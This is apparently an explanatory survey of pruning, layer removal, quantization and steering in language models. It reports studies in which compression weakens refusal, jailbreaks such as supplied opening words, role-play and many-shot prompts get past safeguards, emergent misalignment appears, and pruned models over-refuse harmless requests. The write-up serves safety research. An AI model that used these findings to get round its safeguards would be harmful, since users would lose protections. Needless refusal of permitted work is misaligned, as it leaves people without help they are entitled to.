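Magnitude pruning removes the weights closest to zero. The trouble is that a weight's effect on the output is the weight times its input, so a small weight on a large input can matter more than a large weight on a small one. This happens often in large language models, where a few inputs are about 100 times larger than the rest. Sun, Liu and colleagues therefore proposed Wanda, short for "weights and activations", in *A Simple and Effective Pruning Approach for Large Language Models* (2023). The engineer runs some sample text, called calibration data, through the model and gives the weight from input *j* to output *i* the score

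*S*ᵢⱼ = |*W*ᵢⱼ| × ‖*X*ⱼ‖,

where ‖*X*ⱼ‖ is the square root of the summed squares of input *j* over all the tokens in the sample. Within each row of the matrix, the engineer then removes the weights with the lowest scores, so every output loses the same share.

Suppose *W* has rows (4, 1) and (2, 3), and the engineer wants to remove half the weights. Across a sample of two tokens, the first input takes the values 1 and 0 and the second takes the values 3 and 4, so their norms are 1 and 5. Magnitude pruning removes the two smallest weights, the 1 and the 2. The Wanda scores are (4, 5) in the first row and (2, 15) in the second, so Wanda removes the 4 and the 2. Before pruning, the first output is 7 for the first token and 4 for the second. Magnitude pruning changes these values to 4 and 0, while Wanda changes them to 3 and 4, which is closer overall.

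SparseGPT, Frantar and Alistarh's method, also adjusts the weights that remain. It uses the matrix *H* = *XX*ᵀ, which records how strongly the inputs vary together, much as *C* does in ROME. If the engineer removes weight *w*ₘ from a row, the best correction to that row and the squared error that remains are

*δ* = −(*w*ₘ / [*H*⁻¹]ₘₘ) × (column *m* of *H*⁻¹), and *ε* = *w*ₘ² / [*H*⁻¹]ₘₘ.

In the example, *H* has rows (1, 3) and (3, 25), and *H*⁻¹ has rows (25, −3) and (−3, 1), all divided by 16. For the first row, removing the 4 gives an error of 10.24 and removing the 1 gives an error of 16, so SparseGPT removes the 4. The correction then raises the other weight from 1 to 1.48, because the second input is large when the first is, so it can replace part of the first input's contribution.

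| Method | Matrix after pruning | Total squared error in the outputs |
|---|---|---|
| Magnitude | (4, 0) and (0, 3) | 29 |
| Wanda | (0, 1) and (0, 3) | 20 |
| SparseGPT | (0, 1.48) and (0, 3.24) | 12.8 |

Finding the best correction for every row of a large language model's weight matrix would take far too long, because each row loses different weights and needs its own matrix inverse. SparseGPT works through the columns from left to right and adjusts only the weights it has not yet reached, so all rows can share the same inverses. Frantar and Alistarh used it to prune a model with 175 billion weights in about four hours on one processor.

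At 50% sparsity, where half the weights are zero, the pruning method strongly affects how much perplexity rises. The perplexity of LLaMA-7B on Wikipedia text was 5.68 before pruning and rose to 17.29 with magnitude pruning, 7.26 with Wanda and 7.22 with SparseGPT. Computing the scores took half a second with Wanda and more than three minutes with SparseGPT. With the 2:4 pattern, Wanda raised perplexity to 11.53. For OPT-175B, a much larger model, magnitude pruning raised perplexity from 8.35 to about 43,000, while SparseGPT lowered it slightly to 8.21.

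Larger models also lose less accuracy under these methods. After Wanda pruned 50% of the weights, average accuracy on seven standard tasks fell from 60.0% to 54.2% for LLaMA-7B, but only from 67.0% to 66.7% for LLaMA-65B. Results like the last one cover only a few kinds of task, so they suggest but do not establish that half the weights of a large model are unnecessary.

### Removing layers

*The Unreasonable Ineffectiveness of the Deeper Layers* (Gromov, Tirumala and colleagues, 2024) explains why a model can still work after whole layers are removed. The residual stream is a running sum, so deleting a layer removes only one term from it. The later layers then receive a different input from the one they were trained on, but the difference is small if the deleted layer added little.

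To find such layers, the researchers ran ordinary text through the model and measured the angle between the stream vectors entering and leaving each block of layers, on a scale from 0 (same direction) to 1 (opposite directions). For example, a vector that enters as (3, 4) and leaves as (4, 3) has turned by about 0.09. They deleted the block with the smallest average angle and connected the layers on either side. The deeper layers usually changed the stream least, except for the last one, which changed it a lot.

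Gromov and colleagues removed layers from Llama-2, Mistral-7B and Qwen models, then briefly retrained them. The Llama-2 models lost almost no accuracy on MMLU, a large set of multiple-choice exam questions, until about half their layers had been removed. Accuracy then dropped abruptly to the 25% expected from guessing. The same drop occurred with about 35% of layers removed in Mistral-7B and about 20% in the Qwen models. But even after retraining, the models became steadily worse at predicting the next token, starting with the first layers removed, and any amount of pruning harmed their performance on grade-school mathematics. The researchers suggest that shallow layers hold much of the knowledge and deeper layers are used more for reasoning. A pruned model's MMLU score can therefore stay flat while its other abilities steadily get worse.

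### Healing and the data it uses

Healing is a common name for briefly fine-tuning a pruned model so that the remaining weights adapt to the removal of the others. Sun and colleagues used Wanda to prune LLaMA-7B by 50%, then fine-tuned it while keeping the removed weights at zero. Average accuracy rose from 54.2% to 56.5% with a LoRA adapter and to 58.2% with full fine-tuning, compared with 60.0% for the unpruned model.

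Sun's group and Gromov's both healed their pruned models by training them on C4, a large collection of web text. C4 is a natural choice for recovering general language ability, but it contains few examples of a model calling a software tool or declining a request. Gradient descent only makes the training text more likely, so other behaviours return only if they benefit indirectly.

Dhoka, Pandhare and colleagues directly studied the effect of healing data in *What Breaks and What Comes Back* (2026). They used four instruction-tuned models with 1.2 to 1.7 billion weights, one each from the Llama-3.2, OLMo-2, SmolLM2 and Qwen2.5 families. They removed the layers whose output most resembled their input, taking two of 16 layers each from Llama and OLMo, four of 24 from SmolLM2 and seven of 28 from Qwen. They chose these numbers to make the damage large but still measurable, so the sizes of the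 losses are not comparable between models.

They then tested six abilities. Every model kept at most 5% of its original score on function calling, which requires naming a software tool and supplying the right arguments, and at most 7% on mathematics. The models kept 57% to 87% of their scores on MMLU, a test of knowledge, but guessing alone earns a quarter of the marks on that test. After the researchers corrected for guessing, Llama had no measurable knowledge left.

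For healing, they built six pools of examples, one for each ability except knowledge, plus one general pool. The unpruned version of each model wrote the target responses, so the pruned model learned to imitate its original. With one million tokens divided equally among the pools, function calling recovered to between 54% and 97% of its original score, but mathematics recovered to only between 15% and 38%. With 4.48 million tokens, mathematics reached 29% to 58%. Longer healing lowered SmolLM2's function-calling score from 93% of the original to 77%. The training examples resembled the tests, so recovery on less familiar tasks may be weaker.

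The researchers also tried a planner, a program that ran 21 short trial heals and used the results to divide the tokens. Its plans improved mathematics in two of the four models. However, the trials themselves used 3.48 million tokens, and an equal division given the same total did as well or better in every model.

### What happened to refusal

Dhoka and colleagues measured refusal with 100 unsafe and 100 harmless prompts. The four models refused between 66% and 97% of the unsafe prompts before pruning, and between 29% and 51% afterward. The engineers had chosen which layers to remove only by how little each one changed the residual stream, and had not tried to weaken the safeguards.

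Healing could restore refusal, depending on the data. The unpruned Qwen model refused 97% of unsafe prompts but also 51% of harmless ones, a fault known as over-refusal. Equal healing, which included the refusal examples, restored both behaviors, and the model refused 59% of harmless prompts. The planner allocated no tokens to the refusal examples, and the model healed with that allocation refused only 6% of harmless prompts and 50% of unsafe ones. In SmolLM2, a variant of the planner cut over-refusal from 21% to 8% compared with equal healing, but refusal of unsafe prompts also fell, from 75% to 43%.

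An average of the two rates hides this trade, so an evaluator needs both. For Qwen, the mean of the refusal rate on unsafe prompts and the compliance rate on harmless ones was 73% in the original model and 72% in the planner's version. By that measure the healed model had kept 99% of its safety, even though it had lost almost half of its refusals of unsafe prompts.

The refusal figures depend on a simple classifier, which counts a response as a refusal if any of 27 phrases appears in its first 300 characters. To check the classifier, one of the researchers hand-labelled 240 responses, 30 for each combination of model family and prompt type, without knowing which model had produced them or how the classifier had scored them. The classifier matched the human labels on 92% of the responses, with a Cohen's kappa of 0.84 (0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement). It detected 88% of the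 refusals the human identified, so it slightly undercounts them. An earlier version missed refusals written with a curly apostrophe, which Llama uses, so the researchers rescored everything.

An error of this size cannot explain a fall from 97% to 50%. But it is an overall figure for a sample that mixed unpruned, pruned and healed models, so the classifier may still miss more refusals when a damaged model words them oddly. Dhoka and colleagues also did not judge whether the answers to unsafe prompts were harmful, and a response that is not a refusal may be nonsense that helps no one.

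Pruning can also weaken refusal in somewhat larger models. *Alignment-Constrained Dynamic Pruning for LLMs* (2025) tested Llama-2-7B-Chat with 30% pruning. With a baseline pruning method, the model accepted 35.3% of the prompts it should have refused, compared with 21.6% when the researchers protected the parts they had linked to alignment. The result favours the researchers' own method, but both versions came from the same model, so the choice of what to prune affected refusal.

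### UniComp: knowledge holds up better than reasoning

UniComp, the evaluation by von Rad and colleagues, tested compressed versions of LLaMA-3.1-8B and Qwen-2.5-7B on more than 40 datasets. The table shows some scores as percentages of the original model's, so 100 means no loss. GPTQ is a method of quantization, which stores each weight at lower precision, here 4 bits instead of 16.

| Model | Compression | Knowledge | Reasoning | Instruction following | Safety |
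|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA-3.1-8B | Wanda, 50% | 83.7 | 40.2 | 73.0 | 100.7 |
| LLaMA-3.1-8B | SparseGPT, 50% | 85.5 | 47.5 | 88.3 | 100.9 |
| LLaMA-3.1-8B | GPTQ, 4-bit | 99.9 | 81.2 | 89.4 | 84.4 |
| Qwen-2.5-7B | Wanda, 50% | 90.4 | 79.2 | 84.4 | 76.7 |
| Qwen-2.5-7B | SparseGPT, 50% | 93.4 | 76.5 | 68.9 | 78.3 |
| Qwen-2.5-7B | Wanda, 2:4 | 82.8 | 50.5 | 71.1 | 89.3 |
| Qwen-2.5-7B | GPTQ, 4-bit | 99.1 | 99.1 | 91.1 | 86.8 |

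Pruning hurt reasoning more than knowledge in both models. With Wanda at 50% sparsity, LLaMA's accuracy on the GSM8K mathematics questions fell from 76.8% to 19.5%. Part of the cause is the calibration data. Wanda and SparseGPT normally use C4, which provides little information about which weights matter for mathematics. When von Rad and colleagues used mathematics and science questions instead, a pruned LLaMA model's GSM8K score rose from 36.9% to 55%, and it kept its knowledge scores. The sample included GSM8K questions, so the gain may be smaller on other kinds of reasoning. The result still matches Kwon and colleagues' finding that estimating *C* from Wikipedia for knowledge editing similarly damaged mathematics.

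Safety did not follow this pattern. Across 17 combinations of model and compression method, its rank correlation with overall performance was −0.04, where 1 would mean the two always rise and fall together. The correlations for fairness and privacy were 0.36 and 0.33, and neither was statistically significant. With so few combinations and only two models, the study could easily have missed a moderate relationship. But individual cases also show that performance is a poor guide to safety. Qwen lost much more reasoning ability with the 2:4 pattern than with unrestricted Wanda pruning, yet kept more of its safety score.

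LLaMA's safety score of 100.7 also does not prove that its safeguards were intact, because the score combines resistance to jailbreaks (prompts designed to get around refusals), refusal of misuse and avoidance of over-refusal. A gain on one can cancel a loss on another, as with the healed Qwen model.

### Perplexity and social bias

Rath and Maliakkal tested pruned versions of Gemma-2-9b, Mistral-7B and Phi-3.5-mini for stereotyped answers. They compared random, magnitude and Wanda pruning at 10%, 30%, 50% and 70% sparsity, using 12,148 questions about age, gender, race, religion and social class. The questions leave out the information needed to answer them. A similar question, quoted in *Debias-SparseGPT* (2026) by Proskurina, Metzler and colleagues, describes Susie and Charles taking a driving test and asks who is likely to fail. The right answer is that there isn't enough information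 to tell. Each question has three options, so a model that guesses at random picks the stereotype about 33% of the time.

The results for Wanda at 50% were:

| Model | Perplexity, before and after | Stereotyped answers, before and after |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2-9b | 8.94, 13.10 | 6.5%, 6.5% |
| Mistral-7B | 4.37, 4.52 | 28.2%, 51.9% |
| Phi-3.5-mini | 4.44, 5.66 | 14.9%, 14.4% |

Mistral's perplexity rose by only 3.5%, while its stereotyped answers rose by 83.7%. In the other two models, perplexity got clearly worse but the stereotyped answers barely changed. The change in perplexity was therefore not a reliable sign of whether stereotyped answers had increased. Rath and Maliakkal describe a "Smart Pruning Paradox", in which the method that best preserves fluency amplifies bias the most, but at 50% sparsity only Mistral fits this pattern.

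At 70%, all three models gave stereotyped answers more often than before pruning, at rates between 33% and 41%. Rath and Maliakkal also report that 47% to 59% of the questions that had never produced a stereotyped answer now produced one at least once in five attempts. These figures are weaker evidence of bias than they appear, because a model that guessed independently each time would pick the stereotype at least once in five attempts on 87% of questions. Much of the change at 70% could come from the models losing the ability to recognise missing information. Mistral's 51.9% is well above the rate for guessing, so it is better evidence that the model leaned towards stereotypes.

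Rath and Maliakkal suggest that Wanda keeps the weights that are active on general text and discards those that support cautious answers. They did not test this explanation, though other researchers have used pruning to look for the weights responsible for safety behaviour.

The direction of the change also depends on the test, so an evaluator who uses only one can draw the wrong general conclusion about a model. Proskurina and colleagues removed a quarter of the weights from several models and tested them on two sets of unanswerable questions, UnQover and BBQ (the set that Rath and Maliakkal used). After pruning with Wanda, LLaMA-3.1-8B correctly declined to guess on 42.0% of the UnQover questions, up from 30.1%, but on only 68.2% of the BBQ questions, down from 76.4%. Qwen-2.5-7B changed in the opposite direction, falling from 73.2% to 61.5% on UnQover and rising from 86.3% to 87.5% on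 BBQ. Its MMLU score fell by only 1.5 points.

Their own method changes the calibration data. It uses pairs of sentences that differ only in the group they mention, and adds the differences between their activations to SparseGPT's matrix *H*. This increases the penalty for removing weights that affect how the model distinguishes the groups. For LLaMA, the method raised the UnQover score from 35.6% with ordinary SparseGPT to 60.5%, twice the unpruned model's score, with almost the same perplexity. The improvement on BBQ was much smaller, from 67.1% to 70.7%, which was still below the unpruned model's score.

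### Quantization and changed answers

Quantization keeps every weight but rounds it to one of a smaller set of values. It usually does less damage than pruning, as the UniComp scores show, but an average score can hide its effects too. In *Accuracy is Not All You Need* (2024), Dutta, Kwatra and colleagues compared quantized models with their originals question by question. Accuracy on seven tasks changed by no more than 2%, but up to 13.6% of the answers changed from right to wrong or from wrong to right.

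Changes from correct to incorrect and from incorrect to correct nearly cancel because a model is usually less certain when it is wrong. Rounding slightly changes the probabilities, which can swap the top two options when they are close. In one 4-bit version of Llama-2-70B, 5.0% of the original's correct MMLU answers changed, compared with 13.2% of its incorrect ones. Suppose the original had answered 600 of 1,000 questions correctly. About 30 of those answers would become incorrect. About 53 of the 400 incorrect answers would change, and if 40% of these changed to the right option, 21 would become correct. Accuracy would fall by less than one percentage point, although 51 answers had switched between correct and incorrect.

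Perplexity has the same weakness, since a lower probability for one token can offset a higher probability for another. Dutta and colleagues recommend counting flips or measuring the KL divergence between the two models' predictions, and on MMLU the two measures ranked compressed models almost identically. Flips also showed damage from pruning, rising steadily as the researchers removed more of Llama-2-13B's last layers, while MMLU accuracy hardly changed.

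Flips also matter for bias. Rath and Maliakkal cite a study of 50 quantized models by Hua and colleagues, in which up to 21% of responses switched between biased and unbiased while the overall bias scores moved by less than 2%. Rath and Maliakkal conclude that pruning is the greater danger because, in their own tests, 47% to 59% of the questions that had drawn no stereotyped answers before pruning drew at least one in five attempts afterward. That figure isn't comparable with the 21%, which counts responses that changed in either direction. A fair comparison would apply quantization and pruning to the same model and count changed answers to the same questions in the same way.

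## Pruning as a test of where safety behaviour is stored

Engineers prune a model to save memory by removing the weights that seem to matter least, but researchers can also remove the weights that seem to matter most for one behaviour and see what stops working. They call this a lesion experiment, after studies of people with damage to one part of the brain. Several groups have used these experiments to find which weights a model needs to refuse a harmful request and which it needs to answer one.

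### Necessary weights and sufficient weights

The researcher scores every weight for its importance to a behaviour, sets the highest-scoring weights to zero, and measures that behaviour along with several others. The result is hard to interpret without two comparisons. Removing the same number of randomly chosen weights tests whether any damage of that size would have the same effect. Removing the next-ranked weights tests whether the scores identify particular weights or only a broad group from which any selection would have the same effect.

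If the behaviour fails only when the chosen set of weights is missing, the set is necessary, at least in the model as it stands. It may not be sufficient to produce the behaviour by itself, just as a radio needs its fuse to play but the fuse does not make the sound. To show sufficiency, a researcher would have to add the set to a model that lacks the behaviour and see the behaviour appear.

Backup mechanisms also make pruning results harder to interpret. Suppose a model refuses whenever two internal signals add up to more than 1. If each signal contributes 0.6, removing either one stops the refusal, so both are necessary and neither is sufficient. If each contributes 1.2, removing either one changes nothing. Pruning them one at a time would then suggest that neither is necessary, although the model needs at least one of them to refuse.

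In *Assessing the Brittleness of Safety Alignment via Pruning and Low-Rank Modifications*, an influential early study, Wei, Huang and colleagues (2024) searched two Llama-2-chat models for weights that matter for refusing harmful requests but not for general ability. These made up only about 3% of the weights. Removing them raised the success rate of harmful requests from zero to over 90% but mostly preserved general ability. Safety behaviour therefore depended on a small set of weights and was partly separable from the models' other abilities. However, freezing these weights while fine-tuning the rest of the model protected refusal only against small changes. The researchers suggest that fine-tuning creates new pathways that bypass the original safeguards.

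### The weights behind harmful answers

A 2026 study looked instead for the weights that a model needs to write a harmful answer. The main experiments used Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and the 14- and 32-billion-weight versions of Qwen2.5-Instruct. Because these models usually refuse, the researchers collected harmful answers from versions whose refusal they had disabled, and used 412 of those answers to score the weights.

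The score estimates what would happen to a harmful answer if a weight were zero. Let *L* be the loss, which is the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gives to the answer. For a weight *w*, the score is

*s* = *w* × ∂*L*/∂*w*.

Setting *w* to zero changes the loss by roughly −*s*. This first-order estimate assumes that the loss changes linearly as the weight goes from its current value to zero. If the score is negative, removing the weight would raise the loss and make the harmful answer less likely. The researchers computed a similar score on ordinary instructions but ignored its sign, to protect any weight with a large effect in either direction. They then removed the weights with the most negative scores on harmful answers, except those that ranked high on ordinary instructions.

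Suppose three weights have the values 2, 0.5 and 3, and their gradients on a harmful answer are −0.3, −0.4 and −0.25. Multiplying each weight by its gradient gives scores of −0.6, −0.2 and −0.75. The third weight matters most for the harmful answer, but if it also matters for ordinary instructions, the researchers keep it and remove the first. Removing the first weight raises the loss on the harmful answer by about 0.6, which cuts that answer's probability to about 55% of its earlier value.

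The researchers removed five to ten of every million weights. They measured the effect with StrongREJECT, an automated scorer that rates the harmfulness of an answer from 0 to 1. In the hardest test, they disabled refusal and supplied the opening words of a compliant answer. When pruning was allowed to lower scores on factual questions by up to ten percentage points, harmfulness fell by 97% in Llama and the smaller Qwen model and by 92% in the larger Qwen model.

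Those figures come from validation prompts of the same kind as those used to choose which weights to prune. On a separate set of 150 requests, the same attack was more successful against the pruned models. Pruning lowered Llama's score from 0.67 to 0.35, and the larger Qwen model still scored 0.46 after pruning. Pruning worked better against attacks that left refusal in place. When the researchers translated requests into other languages and added role-play instructions, harmfulness fell by more than 99% in all three models. When they filled the prompt with 256 invented exchanges in which the assistant complied, harmfulness fell by over 90% in the Qwen models but by only 44% in Llama.

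The control experiments support the claim that these particular weights matter. When the researchers instead removed random weights, matched for size and for the number taken from each part of the model, neither harmfulness nor general ability changed. Removing the next-ranked weights did reduce harmfulness, but less than removing the top-ranked ones, and the gap grew as the attacks became stronger. The ranking is therefore informative, but it has no sharp cutoff beyond which weights stop mattering.

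Another control tested whether the method could remove any ability with so little effect on the others. The researchers scored weights for their importance to factual recall and removed those instead. Harmful output and factual accuracy then fell roughly together, so the method does not isolate every ability.

Pruning the weights identified from one category of harm, such as malware, also reduced harmful answers in other categories, even after the researchers removed every example that belonged to both. The sets of weights for different harms overlapped much more with each other than with the weights for trivia questions. This is good evidence that the models write harmful answers using some shared mechanism, rather than a separate one for each kind of harm.

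### How post-training changes the result

Harmful answers were easier to separate from general ability in safety-trained models. Pruning cut harmfulness by 92% in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct but by 48% in the pretrained model it came from, when the loss of factual accuracy was limited to five percentage points. The researchers then followed the change through checkpoints of OLMo-3-7B, copies of the model saved at successive stages of training. The table shows the largest reduction in harmfulness achieved without losing more than ten points of factual accuracy.

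| OLMo-3-7B checkpoint | Reduction with the opening words supplied | Reduction with refusal also disabled |
|---|---|---|
| Pretraining | 47.1% | Not tested |
| Further pretraining | 54.7% | Not tested |
| Training on long texts | 77.6% | Not tested |
| Fine-tuning on example responses | 82.4% | 38.5% |
| Direct preference optimization | 98.0% | 94.1% |
| Reinforcement learning | 99.1% | 95.6% |

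After fine-tuning on example responses, pruning worked mainly by making the model refuse more, so most of the benefit disappeared when the researchers disabled refusal. After direct preference optimization (DPO), which trains a model to favour the better of two responses, the benefit remained even with refusal disabled. The researchers conclude that post-training first adds refusal and later concentrates the mechanism for producing harmful answers in a small set of weights.

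The evidence for the later change depends on how much loss of factual accuracy one accepts. These OLMo checkpoints answer only 43% to 45% of the factual questions before pruning, so a loss of ten points is more than a fifth of their accuracy. If pruning may remove at most a tenth of the original accuracy, the reductions with refusal disabled are 29% after fine-tuning on examples, 37% after DPO and 29% after reinforcement learning, which shows little sign of a trend. The large gap appears only when a greater loss is allowed. The checkpoints also differ in the amount and kind of training, and the researchers say that a controlled experiment would be needed to establish whether DPO itself causes the change.

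Other models fit the pattern less neatly. In the pretrained Qwen models, harmful answers were already easy to separate from general ability, and pruning reduced them by about 93%. These models also refused or gave warnings in 40% to 48% of cases before any instruction training, perhaps because their pretraining text contained examples of refusal. Size matters too, since pruning could not separate the two at all in the 1.5-billion-weight Qwen model.

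### Recognising harm without producing it

A model that can no longer write harmful answers might have lost its understanding of the subject. To check, the researchers asked the pruned models whether requests were harmful and why. Llama's explanations scored 4.2 out of 5 after pruning, compared with 4.6 before, and those of the 14-billion-weight Qwen model scored 3.9, compared with 5.0. Accuracy at recognising harm, averaged over harmful and harmless requests, fell from about 98% to 84% in Llama and from about 99% to 89% in Qwen. Llama called 32% of the harmless requests harmful, up from 2%. Both models were still far above the 50% expected from guessing, while their harmfulness scores fell almost to zero.

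The researchers had to supply the start of each reply to get these results, because the pruned models refused nearly everything that mentioned harm. Pruning raised Qwen's refusal rate on requests to explain why something was harmful from 1% to 99%. A model pruned this way would be hard to use for content moderation, because it would refuse to discuss material it understood.

Removing the weights that support refusal had the opposite effect. The models complied with far more harmful requests, so they could still write harmful answers. Neuropsychologists call this a double dissociation, where one lesion impairs one ability but spares another, and a second lesion does the reverse. It is stronger evidence than a single lesion because it rules out the possibility that one ability is just more fragile. But removing refusal also damaged reasoning about harm. One altered Qwen model explained that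 a request to pirate software was harmful because the phrase "pirate software" was ambiguous.

Pruning the weights behind harmful answers also weakened instruction following and lowered average accuracy on a group of standard reasoning tasks by four or five points. The researchers wrote harmless questions about financial advice, a subject in which models learn to refuse some requests. Llama refused 2% of these before pruning and 70% afterward. The Qwen models still answered almost all of them, but the smaller one began with an apology 73% of the time.

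The change was also partly reversible. After fine-tuning on a few dozen harmful examples, the pruned models produced harmful answers again, though often less useful ones. Asked for a tool to generate fake reviews, the unpruned model wrote a full specification and the pruned model wrote a one-sentence description. StrongREJECT scored these answers 0.95 and 0.81, which exaggerated the recovery. A judge that rated practical usefulness found a clearer difference, but some of the recovered answers were still useful. The knowledge had remained in the model, and a little training made some of it accessible again.

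### Emergent misalignment

Fine-tuning a model on a narrow set of bad examples can make it behave badly on unrelated subjects, which researchers call emergent misalignment. In one study, a model trained on risky financial advice suggested illegal street racing to a user who said they were bored.

The researchers tested whether this spread depends on a small set of weights. They used three collections of 6,000 examples each, covering bad medical advice, risky financial advice and dangerous sports. They fine-tuned a model on 5,000 examples from one collection and had it respond to the prompts from the other 1,000. They then scored each weight's importance on those responses, removed the highest-scoring weights from the original model, and fine-tuned this pruned model on the same 5,000 examples. They counted an answer as emergent misalignment only if it was coherent, badly misaligned and outside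 the subject of the training data.

Pruning the identified weights substantially reduced emergent misalignment, while pruning random weights did not. In most cases, weights identified from one collection worked about as well for another. The pruned models still learned to give bad advice on the subject they had been trained on, scoring almost the same as unpruned models. Pruning therefore limited how far the behaviour spread beyond that subject. The side effects were mostly small, although one Qwen model became clearly worse at coding.

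The researchers explain emergent misalignment by the compact set of weights they found behind harmful answers. If one set of weights serves many kinds of harm, training on one kind should affect the others. Their own control weakens this explanation, because removing the weights for harmful answers reduced emergent misalignment only occasionally, and by much less than removing the weights identified from the bad advice. Harmful answers and emergent misalignment each seem to depend on a shared set of weights, but the two sets seem to be mostly different.

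### Pruning to make a model safer

Si, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Pruning Unsafe Tickets*, use pruning as a practical safety measure. They collect safe and unsafe responses from the model and compute a version of the Wanda score on each group, counting only the activations from the response. Weights that score much higher on unsafe responses than on safe ones are candidates for removal. They prune one matrix at a time, recalculate the scores, and stop when they have removed about 3% of the model, which is thousands of times more than the harmful-answer study removed. The scores need no gradients, and the quickest version took under eight minutes for Mistral-7B on a single processor.

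The table gives results before and after pruning with the most thorough version, which compares several sequences of removals. Another language model rated the quality of answers to ordinary questions out of ten.

| Model | Unsafe answers | Refusals of harmless prompts | Answer quality |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B | 22.8%, 1.2% | 22.7%, 46.0% | 8.07, 7.13 |
| Mistral-7B, 8-bit | 20.7%, 3.8% | 21.0%, 41.0% | 8.13, 7.13 |
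| Mistral-Nemo (12B) | 24.2%, 4.3% | 17.7%, 25.3% | 8.78, 7.67 |
| Mistral-Small (23B) | 15.8%, 3.8% | 16.3%, 24.3% | 8.90, 8.06 |
| Gemma-7B | 5.7%, 1.0% | 42.5%, 65.0% | 7.35, 6.48 |
| Llama-3-8B, further fine-tuned | 20.2%, 3.7% | 43.0%, 24.3% | 8.61, 7.13 |

Pruning doubled over-refusal in Mistral-7B and lowered answer quality in every model. Earlier fine-tuning had damaged the Llama version's safeguards, and that version was the only one that refused fewer harmless prompts after pruning. Without any pruning, an added prompt telling Mistral-7B to put safety first eliminated unsafe answers, but it raised over-refusal to 59.7% and made the model slower. Pruning also reduced the success rates of four automated attacks on Mistral-7B from 46–54% to 1–22%.

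The choice of weights mattered. When Si and colleagues removed 3% of the weights evenly across the model in one pass, 11.2% of answers were still unsafe and answer quality fell sharply to 2.70. But their way of counting unsafe answers probably makes the method look more effective than it is. An answer counts as unsafe only if a classifier flags it and it contains no phrase from a list that includes "illegal" and "unethical". A harmful answer that comes with a warning can therefore be counted as safe, and pruning made cautious phrases more likely. The classifier also missed about three in ten unsafe responses in its developer's tests.

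The name "unsafe tickets" overstates the evidence. It refers to the lottery ticket hypothesis, which holds that a large network contains a small subnetwork sufficient to learn the same task alone. Si and colleagues show that unsafe answers become rare without certain weights, which supports the claim that those weights are necessary for unsafe answers, but not that they are sufficient.

### Is safety training shallow?

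Whether refusal is shallow depends on what "shallow" means. *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep* (2024) mainly uses "depth" to mean how far into a response the safeguards reach, but notes that it could also mean how well they survive later changes to the model. The pruning results suggest that refusal is shallow in the first sense. Si and colleagues found that their model was much less likely to produce the first token of an unsafe answer after pruning. In the harmful-answer study, supplying a few opening words often got an unpruned model past its refusal.

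Other researchers call safety training shallow because refusal depends on few weights. In *Superficial Safety Alignment Hypothesis*, Li and Kim (2024) argue that this training mainly teaches a model to choose between answering and refusing, and so needs only a small part of the network. When they removed 1.3% of the units in Llama-2-7B-Chat, the average success rate of harmful requests rose from 10% to 66%. Removing 14.8% of the units, chosen because they seemed redundant, raised the rate only to 14.6%.

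However, the small number of weights involved is weak evidence that a behaviour is shallow. The harmful-answer study disabled harmful answers by removing a few weights per million, and few people would call the ability to write such answers superficial. The location of the weights is more informative. Pruning within a run of neighbouring layers, between 11% and 16% of the total, was enough to disable refusal, which fits other evidence that refusal depends largely on a single direction in the activations. Pruning within any one quarter of the layers was not enough to disable harmful answers. Even so, refusal is not stored in one particular set of weights. In Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, two methods of selecting which weights to prune both led to refusal being disabled, although the sets they selected had almost no weights in common.

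Evidence conflicts on whether freezing parts of a model during fine-tuning preserves its safeguards. Li and Kim froze 7.5% of a model's components and report that it kept its safeguards, whereas Wei and colleagues found that freezing helped only against small changes. The results do not strictly contradict each other, because Li and Kim selected whole neurons and Wei's group selected individual weights. But freezing the weights needed for refusal cannot guarantee refusal if further training can bypass them.

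A further argument is that refusal involves little reasoning. NC State's *Researchers Pioneer New Technique to Stop LLMs from Giving Users Unsafe Responses* gives Li's example of a model that refuses to explain how to steal money but is more likely to comply if the user says the money will help people. Hu, Datla and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment-Weighted DPO*, tested the idea by disabling attention heads they had linked to reasoning in Llama-2-7B-Chat and Mistral-7B-Instruct. Afterwards, simple classifiers trained on the models' activations could no longer tell true answers from false ones but could still tell safe answers from unsafe ones almost perfectly.

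This is weaker evidence than it looks. Before the lesion, the classifiers were right only a little over 60% of the time on reasoning, even in the later layers, and nearly 100% of the time on safety in every layer, so a small amount of damage could erase the reasoning signal and leave the safety signal. Hu and colleagues also chose the heads from early layers, where accuracy on reasoning was close to chance, so it is doubtful that they found the heads that matter most. They report that benchmark tests agree with their conclusion, but a comparison with randomly chosen heads would be more convincing.

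The experiments suggest that refusal is a fairly shallow control over abilities that remain in the model. According to the harmful-answer study, post-training may also reorganise those abilities in a way that makes harmful answers easier to remove, but this alone does not prevent them. With refusal disabled and the opening words supplied, the unpruned Llama and Qwen models scored between 0.64 and 0.79 for harmfulness.

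## Steering activations and choosing how strongly to steer

Unlike a weight edit or a pruned layer, activation steering is usually easy to switch off, so an engineer can make a model more concise in one conversation and leave it unchanged in the next. The engineer also chooses how strongly to steer. The same vector can have no visible effect at one strength and ruin the text at another, so a claim about a steering vector's effect means little unless it includes the strength used.

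### From activation addition to contrastive activation addition

Researchers had found directions in image generators that made faces smile before anyone steered language models this way. Early work on text used gradient descent to search for a separate vector for each sentence the researchers wanted the model to write. *Steering Language Models With Activation Engineering* (Turner, Thiergart and colleagues, 2023) showed that subtraction could replace this search. Its method, activation addition, runs the model on two short prompts, such as "Love" and "Hate", and subtracts the second set of activations from the first. It then multiplies the result by a chosen strength and adds it to the activations for the user's text. A model that continued "I hate you because" with an insult when unsteered wrote "you are so beautiful" when the love vector was added.

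A vector for weddings, applied at the best layer, raised the share of GPT-2 XL's continuations that used wedding-related words from about 2% to over 90%. Toxic language was harder to change. In the 6.7-billion-weight OPT model, Turner and colleagues cut the average toxicity score from 0.134 to 0.112, but a measure of disfluency rose from 8.9 to 13.8.

*Representation Engineering* (Zou, Phan and colleagues, 2023) had the broader aim of finding directions that correspond to high-level concepts such as honesty, both to detect those concepts inside a model and to control them. One of its techniques takes many pairs of contrasting texts, computes the difference in activations for each pair, and uses the direction along which those differences vary most.

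Panickssery, Gabrieli and colleagues (2023), in *Steering Llama 2 via Contrastive Activation Addition*, averaged the differences instead. Each pair consists of one multiple-choice question with two different answer letters, one of which matches the behaviour. Since the two texts differ by a single token, most of what is specific to the question cancels out. The researchers added the resulting vector at every token after the user's prompt.

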